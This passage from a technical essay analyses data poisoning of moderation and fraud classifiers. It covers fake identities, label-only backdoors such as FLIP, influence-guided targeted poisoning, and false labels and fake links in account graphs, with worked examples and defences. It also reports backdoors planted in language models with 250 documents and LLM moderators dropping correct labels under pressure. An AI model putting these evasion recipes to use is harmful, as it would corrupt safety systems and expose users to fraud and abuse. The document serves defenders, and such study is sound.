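where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are constants and *ε* is the loss of quality that the operator will accept. Then, with probability at least 99%, it can find *βn* items whose average quality is at most *ε* below that of the best *βn*. Neither requirement grows with *n*, so in theory the operator needs to judge no more items for a million sellers than for a thousand.

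The idea behind the theorem is that reliable raters roughly agree with each other, so they form a group containing at least a share *α* of the crowd. If *α* is 20%, at most five separate groups can be that large, and the operator can test each one against its own judgments. In practice two raters may have rated no items in common, so the algorithm has to infer the groups from patterns in the whole table of ratings.

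The operator's own judgments are essential when reliable raters are in the minority. Attackers could create a group of fake raters who copy the reliable raters' pattern of ratings but apply it to a shuffled list of the items. Both groups would be equally consistent, so the ratings alone would not show which one was honest.

Each worker must rate far more items than the operator. Suppose 30% of raters are reliable, and the operator wants the best half of the items and accepts a loss of 0.1 on a quality scale from 0 to 1. With both constants set to 1, the operator would judge about 840 items, which is manageable, but each worker would have to rate about 740,000. Steinhardt and colleagues say the number for workers could probably be lower, but the number for the operator is close to the minimum.

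Even if workers could supply that many ratings, the guarantee covers only average quality. A marketplace that approves 500,000 sellers with *ε* = 0.01 could approve 5,000 fraudulent ones and still meet the guarantee, so the ring's 200 sellers would fit within that margin. The theorem also relies on random assignment, so it doesn't apply to user reports or to volunteers who choose what to rate.

### The cost of an extra identity

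Since *α* is a share of all raters, an attacker who can open accounts freely can push it towards zero. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, the 2002 paper that analysed this problem for networks of computers, asked whether participants could keep out fake identities without a central authority. One way to test whether two identities belong to different machines is to give them tasks that a single machine couldn't complete for both, such as two hard puzzles at once. Douceur proved four limits on such schemes:

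- An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as ten participants.
- If the tests don't all happen at the same time, one attacker can pass them one after another and create any number of identities.
- If newcomers can join when *q* existing members vouch for them, *q* colluding members can admit any number of fakes.
- If members don't coordinate when they test newcomers, even a weak attacker can collect enough vouchers for several identities.

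Douceur concluded that fake identities are always possible without a central authority, except under unrealistic conditions. A platform has a central authority in the company that runs it, but the company usually doesn't know who its users are, so it relies on phone operators or governments to tell people apart. Douceur warned that relying on another organization's system in this way is fragile, because an unrelated change to that system can undermine it.

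A platform that verifies accounts by text message checks each phone number once, so an attacker can rent a number cheaply for the few minutes the check takes, much as in Douceur's second result. The platform could ask for a new code every few months, which would raise attackers' costs by forcing them to keep each number, but it would also lock out honest people who had changed their number.

Stricter rules for buying SIM cards make phone numbers more expensive, as in Japan. But a platform that accepts numbers from any country gains little from this, because attackers can buy them where they are cheap.

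Platforms can also ask for identity documents. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification by a trusted authority as the only approach that could eliminate fake identities completely. However, the authority has to check people manually or in person to ensure that nobody gets two certificates, and these checks are expensive for a large system. It must also detect and cancel lost or stolen identities.

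A document check at registration doesn't prevent someone from selling the account afterwards. *SecuritySnack*, a report on account sellers by the security company DomainTools, found a Chinese-language shop that advertised TikTok accounts as having already passed real-name verification. Another shop sold Google advertising accounts with elevated trust for up to €300 each. A ring that needs ten trusted labellers could afford even that price.

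Identity checks also exclude honest people. Some refugees have no valid documents, some families share a phone, and a dissident may be in danger if a platform's records leak. These groups are often targets of online abuse. If they can't report or label it, the training data will contain fewer examples from the people who recognise it best.

### Fake participants that stop looking alike

An operator can look for accounts that behave too similarly instead of checking who people are. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, tested this idea outside moderation, in federated learning, where several organisations train one model together. Each organisation trains a copy on its own records and sends back only the updated model. The researchers split 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals, which trained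 a model to predict whether patients would die in hospital.

One of the defences they tested, FoolsGold, gives little weight to participants whose updates have been very similar over time. The researchers added 15 fake hospitals that all sent the same random update, making 60% of participants fake. FoolsGold gave the fakes no weight. The model scored 0.888 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, almost the same as its 0.889 without an attack.

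Then each fake hospital added its own random noise. The fakes' updates were now less alike than those of the real hospitals, which all reflected the same medical patterns, so FoolsGold reduced the weight of the real ones. Five of the 15 participants were fake, and their share of the total weight rose from about a third to 100% within 16 rounds. The model's score fell to 0.464.

The attack failed when the fakes added less noise, because FoolsGold still gave them little influence. FoolsGold also withstood ten fakes that trained on real records with inverted labels, because their shared goal kept their updates similar. The successful attack only wrecked the model, whereas a fraud ring wants a precise change. The experiments don't establish whether a ring's fakes could add that much noise and still achieve one.

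The comparison with labels is loose, but honest labellers also resemble each other because they judge the same facts. A ring could vary its accounts' answers on items it doesn't care about until the accounts look more independent than honest labellers do. On clear-cut items, this would require wrong answers, which would lower the accounts' scores on gold items. On items where honest people disagree, it would do the accounts little harm. Similarity checks and gold items therefore work better together than separately, especially if the gold set contains many items with clear answers.

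Tertulino and colleagues also tested an identity check. A trusted authority issued digital credentials to the real hospitals, and the system rejected updates from anyone else. This kept out every fake hospital, regardless of their number or behavior, which was guaranteed as long as the authority was honest and nobody stole its signing key. But it didn't stop real hospitals from misbehaving. When the two largest inverted their labels, the model's score dropped to between 0.20 and 0.81 in three runs, although adding a form of robust aggregation restored it to 0.893. Similarly, identity checks would do little against the real accounts in the Vietnamese reporting network.

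### Reporters with a reputation

User reports need a different kind of check, because nobody assigns them and the platform can't mix in gold items. Facebook tried to estimate which users' reports it could trust.

In August 2018 the Washington Post reported that Facebook had begun to give users a trustworthiness score between zero and one. Some people were reporting news stories as false because they disagreed with them or wanted to hurt the publisher. If professional fact-checkers later confirmed that a story was false, Facebook could give more weight to the next report from the person who flagged it. Facebook said the score was one signal among many and not an overall rating of a person.

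This score depended on fact-checkers' judgments, which a crowd of reporters couldn't vote on, rather than on agreement with other users. However, fact-checkers could examine only a small share of stories, and a patient attacker could build a good record by reporting obvious falsehoods. Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025, so it can no longer use new verdicts from that programme to score reporters there.

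Under Article 22 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a national regulator can name an organisation as a "trusted flagger" if it has expertise in finding illegal content, is independent of the platforms, and reports accurately and objectively. Platforms must give its notices priority, but they still decide each case. Trusted flaggers must publish a report on their notices at least once a year. If a platform finds that one has sent many inaccurate notices, the platform must tell the regulator, which can suspend or withdraw the flagger's status.

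Article 23 requires platforms to temporarily stop processing notices from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones, after first warning them. When deciding whether to suspend someone, platforms must consider how many unfounded notices the person sent, what share of the person's notices were unfounded, how serious the abuse was and, where possible, what the person intended.

This rule works best against individuals who file large numbers of baseless reports. A disguised reporter with 190 valid notices and 10 false ones has an error rate of only 5%. A network with thousands of accounts can file one false notice from each, so that no account does so "frequently". Reports that provoke a target into breaking the rules, like those the Chinese operation described, may not be unfounded. Suspension only affects how the platform handles notices, so the operator has to remove earlier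 false reports from a model's training data separately.

Trusted reporters can also be wrong, and their mistakes may do more damage because reviewers expect them to be right. A group with expertise in copyright may misjudge satire. Someone could also capture a trusted organisation by pressuring it, funding it or joining its staff. The Act requires trusted flaggers to be independent of platforms but allows public bodies, such as police units, to become one. A government could use such a body to silence its critics, and this would be more effective than using a network of fake accounts.

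Stolen accounts are a simpler danger, because a thief who takes over a trusted reporter's account also gets its reputation. The seller who told Vice that one complaint from a verified account was enough to get someone banned was exploiting the same kind of trust. To limit the damage, an operator can send a random sample of trusted reports to reviewers who don't know who filed them.

Trusted flaggers are a poor source of training data on their own because they report only suspected illegal content. Their notices contain no examples of normal accounts and few examples of content that breaks a platform's rules but not the law. A model trained only on their notices would learn most about the subjects these organisations cover.

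### Replacing the crowd with a language model

Some of the workers these checks assess may be bots. Requesters often include attention checks, simple questions that a careless worker is likely to get wrong. Pei and Yue (2022) presented AC-EasyPass, a model that answers multiple-choice attention checks by ranking the possible answers. The study showed that bots could pass such checks, but it didn't measure how many workers used bots.

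Today's language models can answer much harder questions, so good answers to gold items are no longer evidence that a worker is human. A bot that labels items correctly does no direct harm, but it makes an attacker easier to disguise, since a program can produce the 190 honest answers while the attacker supplies only the 10 false ones. Also, if many workers secretly use the same model, they will make the same mistakes, and Dawid-Skene will treat their agreement as a sign of reliability.

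Alternatively, an operator could replace the crowdworkers with a language model. A fraud ring could then no longer join the labelling workforce or gain votes by opening more accounts, as it can in a marketplace open to anyone.

However, the ring would still control what its sellers write, and it could test versions of a profile on a publicly available model until one passed. It could also change the layout of the text, as in the evasion attacks that Yang and colleagues studied. The ring could also exploit feedback, since Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* that language models used for moderation often abandon correct labels when a supposed reviewer disputes them.

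Machine labels also need some of the same checks as human ones. Five answers from one model aren't independent, so a majority vote among them can't correct a mistake the model makes consistently. The operator still needs trusted human answers to measure how often the model is wrong, and the random sample used for this can miss a small group of targeted accounts as easily as it can with human labels.

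A language model that reads a seller's profile can't detect fraud that the text doesn't reveal, such as never shipping anything, but buyers can. A marketplace therefore still needs user reports, even if a model does the rest of the labelling. Using both makes an attack harder, because a ring of fraudulent sellers has to get its profiles past the model and also outweigh its customers' complaints. Experts have limited time, which they can sensibly spend on cases where the model and the users disagree.

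## How corrupted labels change a content classifier

A content classifier learns which features of a post go with each label, partly from false labels that survive aggregation and the checks on labellers. The damage depends less on the number of false labels than on what they have in common. Errors scattered at random partly average out, because correct labels on similar posts outnumber them. Fewer correct labels contradict errors that share a topic, a group of speakers or a phrase, so the classifier can learn to repeat those errors on similar posts.

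### Fifty wrong labels

Suppose a platform trains a simple classifier on 10,000 posts, of which 2,000 are abusive and 8,000 acceptable. Fifty of the abusive posts carry the label "acceptable", a poisoning rate of 0.5%. For each word or phrase, the classifier calculates how much more common it is in one class than in the other:

evidence for "abusive" = [(*a* + 1) / (*A* + 2)] / [(*b* + 1) / (*B* + 2)]

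*A* and *B* are the numbers of posts labelled "abusive" and "acceptable", and *a* and *b* are the numbers of posts in each group that contain the phrase. The small added numbers prevent division by zero. The table compares two cases. In the first, the phrase is a common insult and the 50 errors fall on random abusive posts. In the second, the phrase is rare and all 50 errors fall on posts that contain it.

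| Phrase | Where it appears | With correct labels | With 50 wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common insult | 400 abusive posts, 20 acceptable ones | 76 to 1 for "abusive" | 52 to 1 for "abusive" |
| Rare phrase | 50 abusive posts, no others | 204 to 1 for "abusive" | 12 to 1 for "acceptable" |

Random errors make the insult weaker evidence of abuse, but it remains strong evidence. The concentrated errors turn the rare phrase from evidence of abuse into evidence that a post is harmless. If the other words in a new post make it 90% likely to be abusive, adding the phrase lowers the estimate to 42%, and a platform that removes posts above 50% will leave it up. A post that starts at 99% falls only to 89%, so the phrase doesn't save the most blatant abuse from removal.

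More flexible classifiers may learn a stronger rule than this. Everything else in the 50 posts points to abuse, so the phrase is the only feature that can explain their labels. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025), a paper on backdoors in text classifiers, calls the result a "shortcut" from the trigger to the label.

The attack depends on the phrase being rare. If another 100 correctly labelled abusive posts contained the phrase, it would still count 8 to 1 towards "abusive". The size of the dataset hardly matters. In a set of 10 million posts with the same proportion of abuse, 50 false labels on a phrase that nobody else used would make it count about 13 to 1 towards "acceptable", although the poisoning rate would be only 0.0005%.

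Researchers have found a similar effect in language models, according to eWeek's *Poisoning AI Models Just Got Scarier*. They needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger model had learned from more than 20 times as much text. The documents made up 0.00016% of the larger model's training data. These models generated text and the attackers supplied whole documents, so that number doesn't apply to labels on posts. But the finding suggests that a low overall error rate should give an operator little reassurance.

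Datasets that nobody has poisoned also contain such shortcuts. *Enhancing Training Data Quality through Influence Scores for Generalizable Classification*, a study of sexism detection, says that poor labels and accidental links between words and labels are a particular problem in datasets of harmful language. An operator who discovers that a certain phrase makes a classifier less likely to flag a post may therefore have found either an attack or an accidental pattern in the training data.

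### Turning existing comments against a target

An attacker can also get a single comment past a classifier without any special phrase. Enneifer, Baccini and colleagues (2025), in *The perils of stealthy data poisoning attacks in misogynistic content moderation*, studied an attacker who wants it to pass specific misogynistic comments. The attacker searches the training data for "opponents", examples that push the model away from the correct answer on the target comment, and adds copies or paraphrases of them to the training set.

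The term comes from TracIn, a method of estimating how much each training example affects a prediction. A model learns in small steps, each of which changes its parameters to reduce its error on some examples. TracIn looks at saved versions of the model from different points in training and adds up

influence of *z* on *x* = Σ *ηₜ* · ∇*L*(*wₜ*, *z*) · ∇*L*(*wₜ*, *x*)

Here *z* is a training comment, *x* is the target with its correct label, *wₜ* is a saved version of the model and *ηₜ* is the size of the learning step at that point. *L* is the model's error, and ∇*L* is the direction of parameter change that increases it. Learning from *z* also reduces the error on *x* if the directions for the two comments agree. If they conflict, the sum is negative and *z* is an opponent. A harmless comment that uses the same slang as the target might be an opponent, because learning that it is acceptable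 also makes the model more likely to treat the target as acceptable.

Enneifer and colleagues tested the attack on two datasets. They report that a small fraction of malicious inputs can change the classification of a target, while performance on other comments stays virtually the same. The attack also transferred between models, so an attacker could choose the comments with one model and use them against another.

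If the added comments keep their original labels, and those labels were correct, this is a clean-label attack. Removing duplicates would catch exact copies but not paraphrases. The attacker still has to get the comments into the training set, which on a live platform would mean posting them and hoping the operator samples them for labelling.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that evaluations of these attacks report success rates averaged over randomly selected targets. An average of 50% could mean that every comment has an even chance of getting through, or that half get through easily and the rest almost never do. Attackers don't choose targets at random. Someone who only needs some abusive comment to get through can pick one that the classifier was already unsure about, whereas someone who needs a particular comment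 to get through may fail.

### Models that learn who gave each label

A standard classifier learns to predict a post's label without regard to who supplied it. Ferdinan and Kocoń simulated attackers who marked Reddit comments as negative, and compared such a classifier with "personalised" models, which predict how a particular person would label a comment. Their simplest, User-ID, adds a code for the labeller to the text. If attackers label every comment containing "god" as negative, this model can learn that those people do so, rather than that such comments are negative.

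The task was predicting sentiment, not detecting offensive language. In one experiment, half of the labellers were malicious and falsified each of their labels with a set probability. All the comments contained at least one of the attackers' 15 chosen words. Ferdinan and Kocoń measured how much of the variation in honest people's labels each model could explain:

| Chance that a malicious labeller falsifies a label | Standard model | User-ID |
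|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24.9% | 28.2% |
| 37.5% | 19.7% | 27.5% |
| 50% | 13.6% | 26.7% |

In the last row, roughly a quarter of all labels were false, assuming the two halves labelled similar amounts. The standard model lost almost half its explanatory power, while User-ID lost very little.

The other experiment, in which malicious labellers always lied about comments containing the words, gave a weaker result. With up to 30% malicious labellers, the differences between the models weren't statistically significant. At 40%, User-ID and a more elaborate personalised model, HuBi-Medium, were both clearly better than the standard one. At 50%, only HuBi-Medium was. Ferdinan and Kocoń think User-ID would need more labellers per comment to do better. No comment in their data had more than five.

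The attackers chose common words, such as "man", "government" and "religion". Honest people had also labelled many comments containing these words, which may be why the standard model withstood the attack until there were many attackers. The model would not have had this protection if the attackers had chosen a rare phrase.

A platform would also have trouble using these models for moderation. It needs one decision about each post, so it has to choose whose judgement to predict. The researchers measured accuracy only for honest labellers, and they already knew who those were. If a platform averages the predictions for all labellers, the attackers regain influence in proportion to their numbers. Attackers who mostly answer honestly are also hard to model, because 10 lies among 200 answers reveal little about a person's habits.

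### A backdoor made only of labels

When an operator sends its own images out for labelling, workers can plant a backdoor in the classifier without editing the images. FLIP, a label-only attack that Jha and colleagues published in 2023, made an image classifier call trucks "deer" whenever a faint wave pattern covered the picture.

FLIP chooses the labels so that training on clean images resembles training on triggered ones. It has three stages:

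1. The attacker trains a model with an ordinary backdoor, using images that carry the trigger, and saves versions of it along the way.
2. From a saved version, the attacker compares two learning steps. One uses the triggered images. The other uses the same images without the trigger, but with adjustable labels, such as 70% truck and 30% deer. The attacker changes these labels until the two steps move the model in nearly the same way.
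3. The attacker picks the images whose adjusted labels favour a wrong class most strongly and gives them that class as their label.

To compare the steps in the second stage, let *S* be the model's parameters at the start, *P* the parameters after the step on triggered images and *Q* those after the step on clean images. The attacker minimises

‖*P* − *Q*‖² / ‖*P* − *S*‖²

which is zero when both steps lead to the same model. If that happened at every step, clean images with false labels would reproduce the backdoored model exactly. In practice the match is imperfect, but it is close enough to transfer the backdoor.

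Most of FLIP's effect comes from the choice of which images to relabel. Jha and colleagues compared FLIP with an attack that relabelled random images from the class they wanted the model to misjudge.

| Labels changed | Share of training data | Success with FLIP | Success with random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 87.2% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 99.4% | 16.2% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 99.8% | 23.0% |

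Random relabelling reached 94.9% with 5,000 changed labels, which covers every training image in the class. A model trained on those labels would misjudge the whole class with or without the trigger. Its overall accuracy fell to 83%.

FLIP worked less well in some other conditions. With a trigger that changed only three pixels, 1,500 false labels gave a success rate of 29.9%. The same number gave 40.2% against a large model that had already been trained on other images and had only its last layer retrained. The 40.2% result is relevant to moderation because companies often adapt an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Success was usually still high when the attacker prepared the labels on one small network and the victim trained a different one, at 98% in one pairing.

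Knowledge of the images mattered more. With 1,500 false labels, an attacker who had 20% of the training images reached 21.8%, compared with 74.1% for one who had 40% and 92.4% for one who had 60%. A ring of workers is in a similar position, since it sees only the images it receives. A ring with a fifth of the images would have to mislabel 15% of them to reach 21.8%, and gold items or a second opinion might well reveal this. Computing time is no obstacle, as Jha and colleagues estimate it at just under one hour on a graphics processor.

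Labels can also come from a model. Jha and colleagues found that a student model trained on the answers of an ordinary backdoored teacher didn't inherit the backdoor. But when they designed the teacher's answers to transfer it, giving a percentage for each class, the backdoor passed to the student with 99% success, even though each answer mixed true and poisoned labels in a ratio of four to one. An operator that replaces crowdworkers with a downloaded model therefore still depends on whoever made the model for trustworthy labels.

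*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that clean-label attacks generally succeed less often, even at higher poisoning rates, so controlling the labels gives an attacker an advantage. FLIP's results, however, are for small photographs. A trigger phrase in text is either present or absent, and these experiments did not test whether labels alone could teach a text classifier to react to a phrase it had never seen.

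### Training that expects wrong labels

Many methods for handling careless labelling assume that mistakes are unrelated to a post's content. An operator might estimate that 2.5% of abusive posts carry the label "acceptable" and correct the training for that rate. In the earlier example, with its 50 false labels, 2.5% is the right average, but the rate is 100% for posts with the rare phrase. If those 50 posts were abusive, a 2.5% rate would mean about one or two wrong labels among them. Since all 50 are labelled "acceptable", the method treats them as acceptable.

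Stopping training early is another possible defense. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) tested attacks in which a chosen phrase changed a model's output, for example by making a translation system render "iced coffee" as "hot coffee". Stopping sooner reduced the effect but also lowered accuracy somewhat. Models tend to learn common patterns before rare exceptions, which would explain both results. A moderation model stopped early could be worse at recognizing new slang and threats in less common languages, which are also rare in the training data.

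Operators can compare each label with those of similar examples. A textbook hosted by eCampusOntario describes a method that finds an example's nearest neighbours and, if enough of them share a label, gives the example that label. This can repair scattered errors but may make concentrated ones worse, because when 50 closely similar posts are falsely labelled, each has neighbours with the same false label. If an honest worker had correctly labelled one more such post, the method could replace that label with the false one.

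Whether the false labels sit near each other depends on how the operator measures similarity. Many defences use the internal features of a model trained on the suspect labels. Dey and Islam showed how badly this can work against FLIP. They calculated the share of each image's neighbours that had a different label, then checked how often a wrongly labelled image scored higher than a correctly labelled one. Guessing would give 50%. For dogs relabelled mostly as cats, the result was 54.6% with features from the poisoned model, which had learned to group the mislabelled dogs with cats. It was 96.7% with features from DINOv2, a public image model that had not been trained on any of the labels.

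The equivalent for text would be a language model trained separately. It might place a harassing post near other harassment regardless of the phrase the attacker added, so the false label would stand out. But if the 50 posts also shared an unusual subject, even an independent model might group them together, and their labels would look consistent.

### What removing suspicious labels costs

The best defence that Jha and colleagues tried, SPECTRE, searches a trained model's features for groups of examples that don't fit their class. It cut FLIP's success rate from 99.8% to 1.7%, whereas two simpler methods left it at about 80% or more. Dey and Islam also found that SPECTRE protected against FLIP, but to remove 1,500 false labels, it deleted 20% of every class, or 10,000 images. At least 8,500 of the deleted images had correct labels.

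Their own audit uses DINOv2 features to compare each image with the average image of every class, and deletes images that fit another class much better than their labelled class. For trucks relabelled as deer, it deleted only 6% of the data and produced a model that was more accurate and harder to trigger than SPECTRE's. But on three pairs of more similar classes, such as dogs and cats, about a quarter of the attack survived.

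Dey and Islam trace this to the number of images an attacker can relabel without arousing suspicion. No truck images could pass as deer, but 265 dog images could pass as cats. Moderation is probably closer to the case of dogs and cats. Few people would mistake a recipe for a threat, but harassment and rough joking between friends often use the same words.

An operator also can't assume that the false labels are where it expects them. In the attack on trucks, 203 of the 1,500 false labels were on images of something other than trucks, and 291 were labels other than "deer". A search confined to images labelled "deer" would have missed those 291.

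How well a detector found false labels did not reliably predict how safe the resulting model was. Confident Learning, a standard method that uses a model's own predictions to find probable labelling errors, ranked the false labels better than Dey and Islam's audit on two of the four pairs. But on dogs and cats, the model trained after Confident Learning's deletions was 2.6 times as vulnerable to the trigger. Beyond a certain point, removing more false labels did not reduce the attack's success. An operator comparing defences therefore has to retrain the model with each one and test the result.

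Dey and Islam also simulated an adaptive attacker who used the defender's image model and scoring code to choose less conspicuous images. Their own type of audit, which had performed best against the ordinary attack, was the first to fail. They consider this attacker relatively weak because it chose which images to mislabel but didn't redesign the false labels.

### Tracing a mistake to its source

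Defenders can also use the calculation that Enneifer and colleagues used to find opponents. When a moderator finds an abusive post that the classifier wrongly passed, the operator can calculate which training examples contributed most to that decision, inspect them, remove those with false labels and retrain the classifier. In the example with 50 false labels, the most influential posts would probably contain the same phrase, which would expose the pattern even if each label looked like an honest mistake.

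This method is better at explaining attacks than preventing them because it needs a known error, which operators usually find only after the harm has occurred. An operator that deletes every influential example will also lose correct labels on borderline posts, which the classifier uses to learn where the boundary lies.

*PoisonSpot* (Hailemariam and Eshete, 2025) describes a system that records how individual examples change the model's parameters during training, traces suspicious changes back to those examples and flags the riskiest for rejection. The system is designed for clean-label backdoors. Recording these changes for every example takes much more work than ordinary training, and an attacker could respond by spreading the same effect over more examples.

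### Holding back new labels

An operator could also wait before training on new labels. During the delay, users can appeal, reviewers can correct mistakes, and the platform can identify fake accounts and discard their submissions. Unlike later removal, this deals with false labels before any deployed model has learned from them.

A partial clean-up could help. If the platform discarded 25 of the 50 false labels during the delay, the rare phrase would count about 6 to 1 towards "acceptable" instead of 12 to 1. The post that fell from 90% to 42% would then score 59%, and the platform would remove it. Discarding 45 would leave the phrase with almost no effect.

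None of the studies here measured how well a delay works on a real platform. The benefit depends entirely on what the operator learns while it waits. Disguised accounts that behave well for months would pass, as would real people who lie occasionally. Bursztein's advice to run the new classifier beside the old one would also miss a trigger that nobody is using yet, because the two will agree on live traffic.

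If operators delay training on new labels, the classifier falls out of date when spammers or harassers change tactics. But retraining quickly is also risky. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) poisoned a safety classifier that was retrained on attacks seen in use, at a poisoning rate of 1%. As a compromise, operators could apply new labels quickly through temporary rules that moderators can withdraw, and add the labels to the permanent training data later.

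### Filters for unusual submissions

Automatic filters can check contributions for anything unusual before training. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested four such filters on data for adapting a language model to mathematics, with 100 poisoned examples mixed in with 5,040 honest ones. The poisoned examples were meant to make the finished model reveal other contributors' questions, rather than to attack a moderation classifier.

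The best filter, a text anomaly detector called CVDD, caught 39% of the poisoned examples when it examined only the responses. Of the examples it flagged, 37% were poisoned. The usual summary of these two figures is the F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the filter flags. A perfect filter scores 1, and CVDD scored 0.378. When it looked at the questions instead, it caught nothing. Another detector found 40% of the poison in one test, but only 2% of what it flagged was poisoned, about what random selection would achieve. A language model asked to judge the quality and safety of each example caught 4%.

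The defender had an advantage in these tests that a real operator wouldn't have. Furukawa and Oprea knew that about 2% of the data was poisoned, so they set the three anomaly detectors to flag 2%.

The filters failed mainly because the poisoned examples were well-written text on the expected subject. False labels would be even harder for them to detect, because an ordinary abusive post that a worker marks "acceptable" contains no unusual text to flag. Filters that check only the text would detect a strange trigger phrase more easily, but they would also flag new slang, dialects and languages that few users write in. If the operator deleted those posts automatically, the classifier would have fewer correct examples of them, and an attacker would need fewer false labels to teach it a rule about them.

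## How false labels and fake links spread through an account graph

In a text classifier, a false label mostly affects posts that resemble the mislabelled one. In a detector that uses an account graph, it can also affect accounts that share nothing with the mislabelled account except a link. The fraud ring can therefore protect a seller without changing that seller's label or profile, either by corrupting the labels of the seller's neighbours or by giving the seller different neighbours.

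### How scores travel along links

Older graph detectors start from a few accounts with known labels and spread that information to the rest. Wang, Jia and Gong (2018) report in *Graph-based Security and Privacy Analytics via Collective Classification with Joint Weight* that Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, used this approach to find fake accounts and that the security company Symantec used it to find malware.

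One fast version is the subject of Wang and Gong (2019), in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*. It has three steps:

1. Give every account a starting score *q*. The score is +*θ* if the operator has labelled the account fraudulent, −*θ* if the label is "normal" and 0 if there is no label.
2. For each account, multiply the current scores of its neighbours by a weight *w* and add them to its own starting score.
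3. Repeat step 2 until the scores settle. An account whose final score *p* is negative counts as normal.

For the whole graph at once, the final scores satisfy

*p* = *q* + (*A* ⊙ *W*)*p*

*A* is a table with a 1 for every pair of linked accounts and a 0 for every other pair. *W* is a table of the same size with *w* in every cell. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two tables entry by entry, which leaves *w* for linked pairs and 0 for the rest.

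If the scores settle, the equation is equivalent to an endless sum:

*p* = *q* + *wAq* + *w*²*A*²*q* + *w*³*A*³*q* + …

The second term covers labels one link away, the third covers routes of two links, and so on. A label's influence shrinks by a factor of *w* with each link it crosses, but an account receives influence along every route that reaches it. Every term is proportional to *θ*, so doubling *θ* doubles all the scores and doesn't change any decisions.

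The weight matters more because the scores may never settle if it is too large. If every account had 44 neighbours, a weight of 0.1 could multiply the scores by 4.4 each round. Wang and Gong used 0.01 in their experiments. The example below uses 0.1 because it has only a few links.

### A fraud account that passes

Suppose *w* = 0.1 and *θ* = 0.5. One of the ring's sellers has no label and is linked only to a known fraudster. The fraudster's score of +0.5 adds 0.1 × 0.5 = +0.05 to the seller's score, so the detector flags the seller.

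The ring now links the seller to two fake accounts that carry false "normal" labels. Each contributes 0.1 × (−0.5) = −0.05, and the seller's total becomes about −0.05. Scores also flow back from the seller to its neighbours, but this changes the result only in the third decimal place.

| Neighbours of the fraud account | Final score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A known fraudster | about +0.05 | Caught |
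| The fraudster and two unlabelled fake accounts | about +0.05 | Caught |
| The fraudster and one fake account labelled "normal" | 0 | Tie |
| The fraudster and two fake accounts labelled "normal" | about −0.05 | Passes |

The attack needs both false labels and fake links, because an unlabelled fake account has no score of its own to pass on, and a falsely labelled one doesn't affect a seller it has no path to. Users can only report accounts as bad, so to get false "normal" labels the ring would need labellers or raters who can answer "normal", or fake accounts quiet enough to end up in a random sample that the operator treats as normal.

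The false labels also affect accounts linked to the seller. Another fraud account, linked only to this seller, scored about +0.005 before the attack and about −0.005 after it, so it passes too. The number of false labels required depends on the seller's neighbourhood, not on the size of the platform. A seller linked to four known fraudsters would need five falsely labelled neighbours, whether the marketplace had a thousand accounts or a billion.

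The ring could also use the same arithmetic to hurt an honest competitor. It could let the operator catch a few throwaway accounts that it links to the competitor's account. Each would add 0.05 to the competitor's score. This would be a clean-label attack, because the throwaway accounts' "fraudulent" labels would be correct, and it would be easy wherever links need no consent.

Wang and colleagues describe a rule for one-way links under which following a fraudster counts against an account but being followed by one doesn't, so fraudsters can't make an account look suspicious by following it. However, being followed by a normal account still counts in an account's favour, so two accounts falsely labelled normal could protect the ring's seller by following it.

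### One layer of a graph neural network

A graph neural network also combines information from neighbours, but it works with a list of features for each account instead of one score. Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach (2026), in *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning*, give the formula for a layer of a common type, the graph convolutional network (GCN). With *M* for the learned weights, it is

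new *hᵢ* = ReLU(*M* · mean of *hⱼ*)

The mean covers account *i* and all its neighbours. *M* is a table of numbers that the network learns in training, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. A second layer repeats the calculation on the new lists, so each account's result depends on accounts up to two links away.

Suppose the network averages one feature, the share of buyers who complained, across a seller and its linked accounts. The ring's seller has a complaint rate of 80% and the known fraudster has 90%, so the average is 85%. Links to two fake shops with rates of 10% lower the average to 47.5%. If the network has learned to flag averages above 60%, the seller passes without the ring adding any false labels.

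False labels affect a GCN during training, when the network adjusts *M* to reproduce them, whereas in score propagation a label is the starting score that spreads along the links. A false label on a fake account trains the network to treat the averaged features of that account's neighbourhood as normal. The network then does the same for similar neighbourhoods anywhere in the graph, including ones with no link to the fake account.

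### Labels, links and new nodes

The worked example mixed false labels with new links, but most studies allow the attacker only one kind of change.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | When |
|---|---|---|
| Label poisoning | Labels of existing nodes | Before training |
| Link manipulation | Links of the attacker's nodes | Before the detector calculates its scores |
| Node injection | New nodes, with their own features and links | In the experiments below, after training |

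Link manipulation is hard to classify as poisoning or evasion. Wang and Gong describe their attack as evasion, and it changes no labels. But score propagation has no separate trained model. It calculates every account's score from the labels and the graph together, so changing a link alters the data used to calculate all the scores.

### Changing labels

Liu, Si and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning*, attacked a related method called label propagation. It keeps the known labels fixed and chooses the remaining scores *ŷ* to minimise

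½ Σ *Sᵢⱼ*(*ŷᵢ* − *ŷⱼ*)²

where *Sᵢⱼ* measures how similar items *i* and *j* are. Very similar items must therefore have nearly the same score. Unlike in the earlier method, a label's influence doesn't automatically fade with distance. A cluster that contains one labelled item and has only weak ties to the rest takes almost all its information from that item, and changing its label changes the whole cluster.

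One test used images of handwritten 1s and 7s. According to the paper's abstract, two false labels out of 50 were enough to reduce the method to guessing. The results section gives the number as three, with accuracy falling from 98.5% to 50%. With 1,000 labelled images the attack needed five false labels, and on a harder text dataset it needed about 30.

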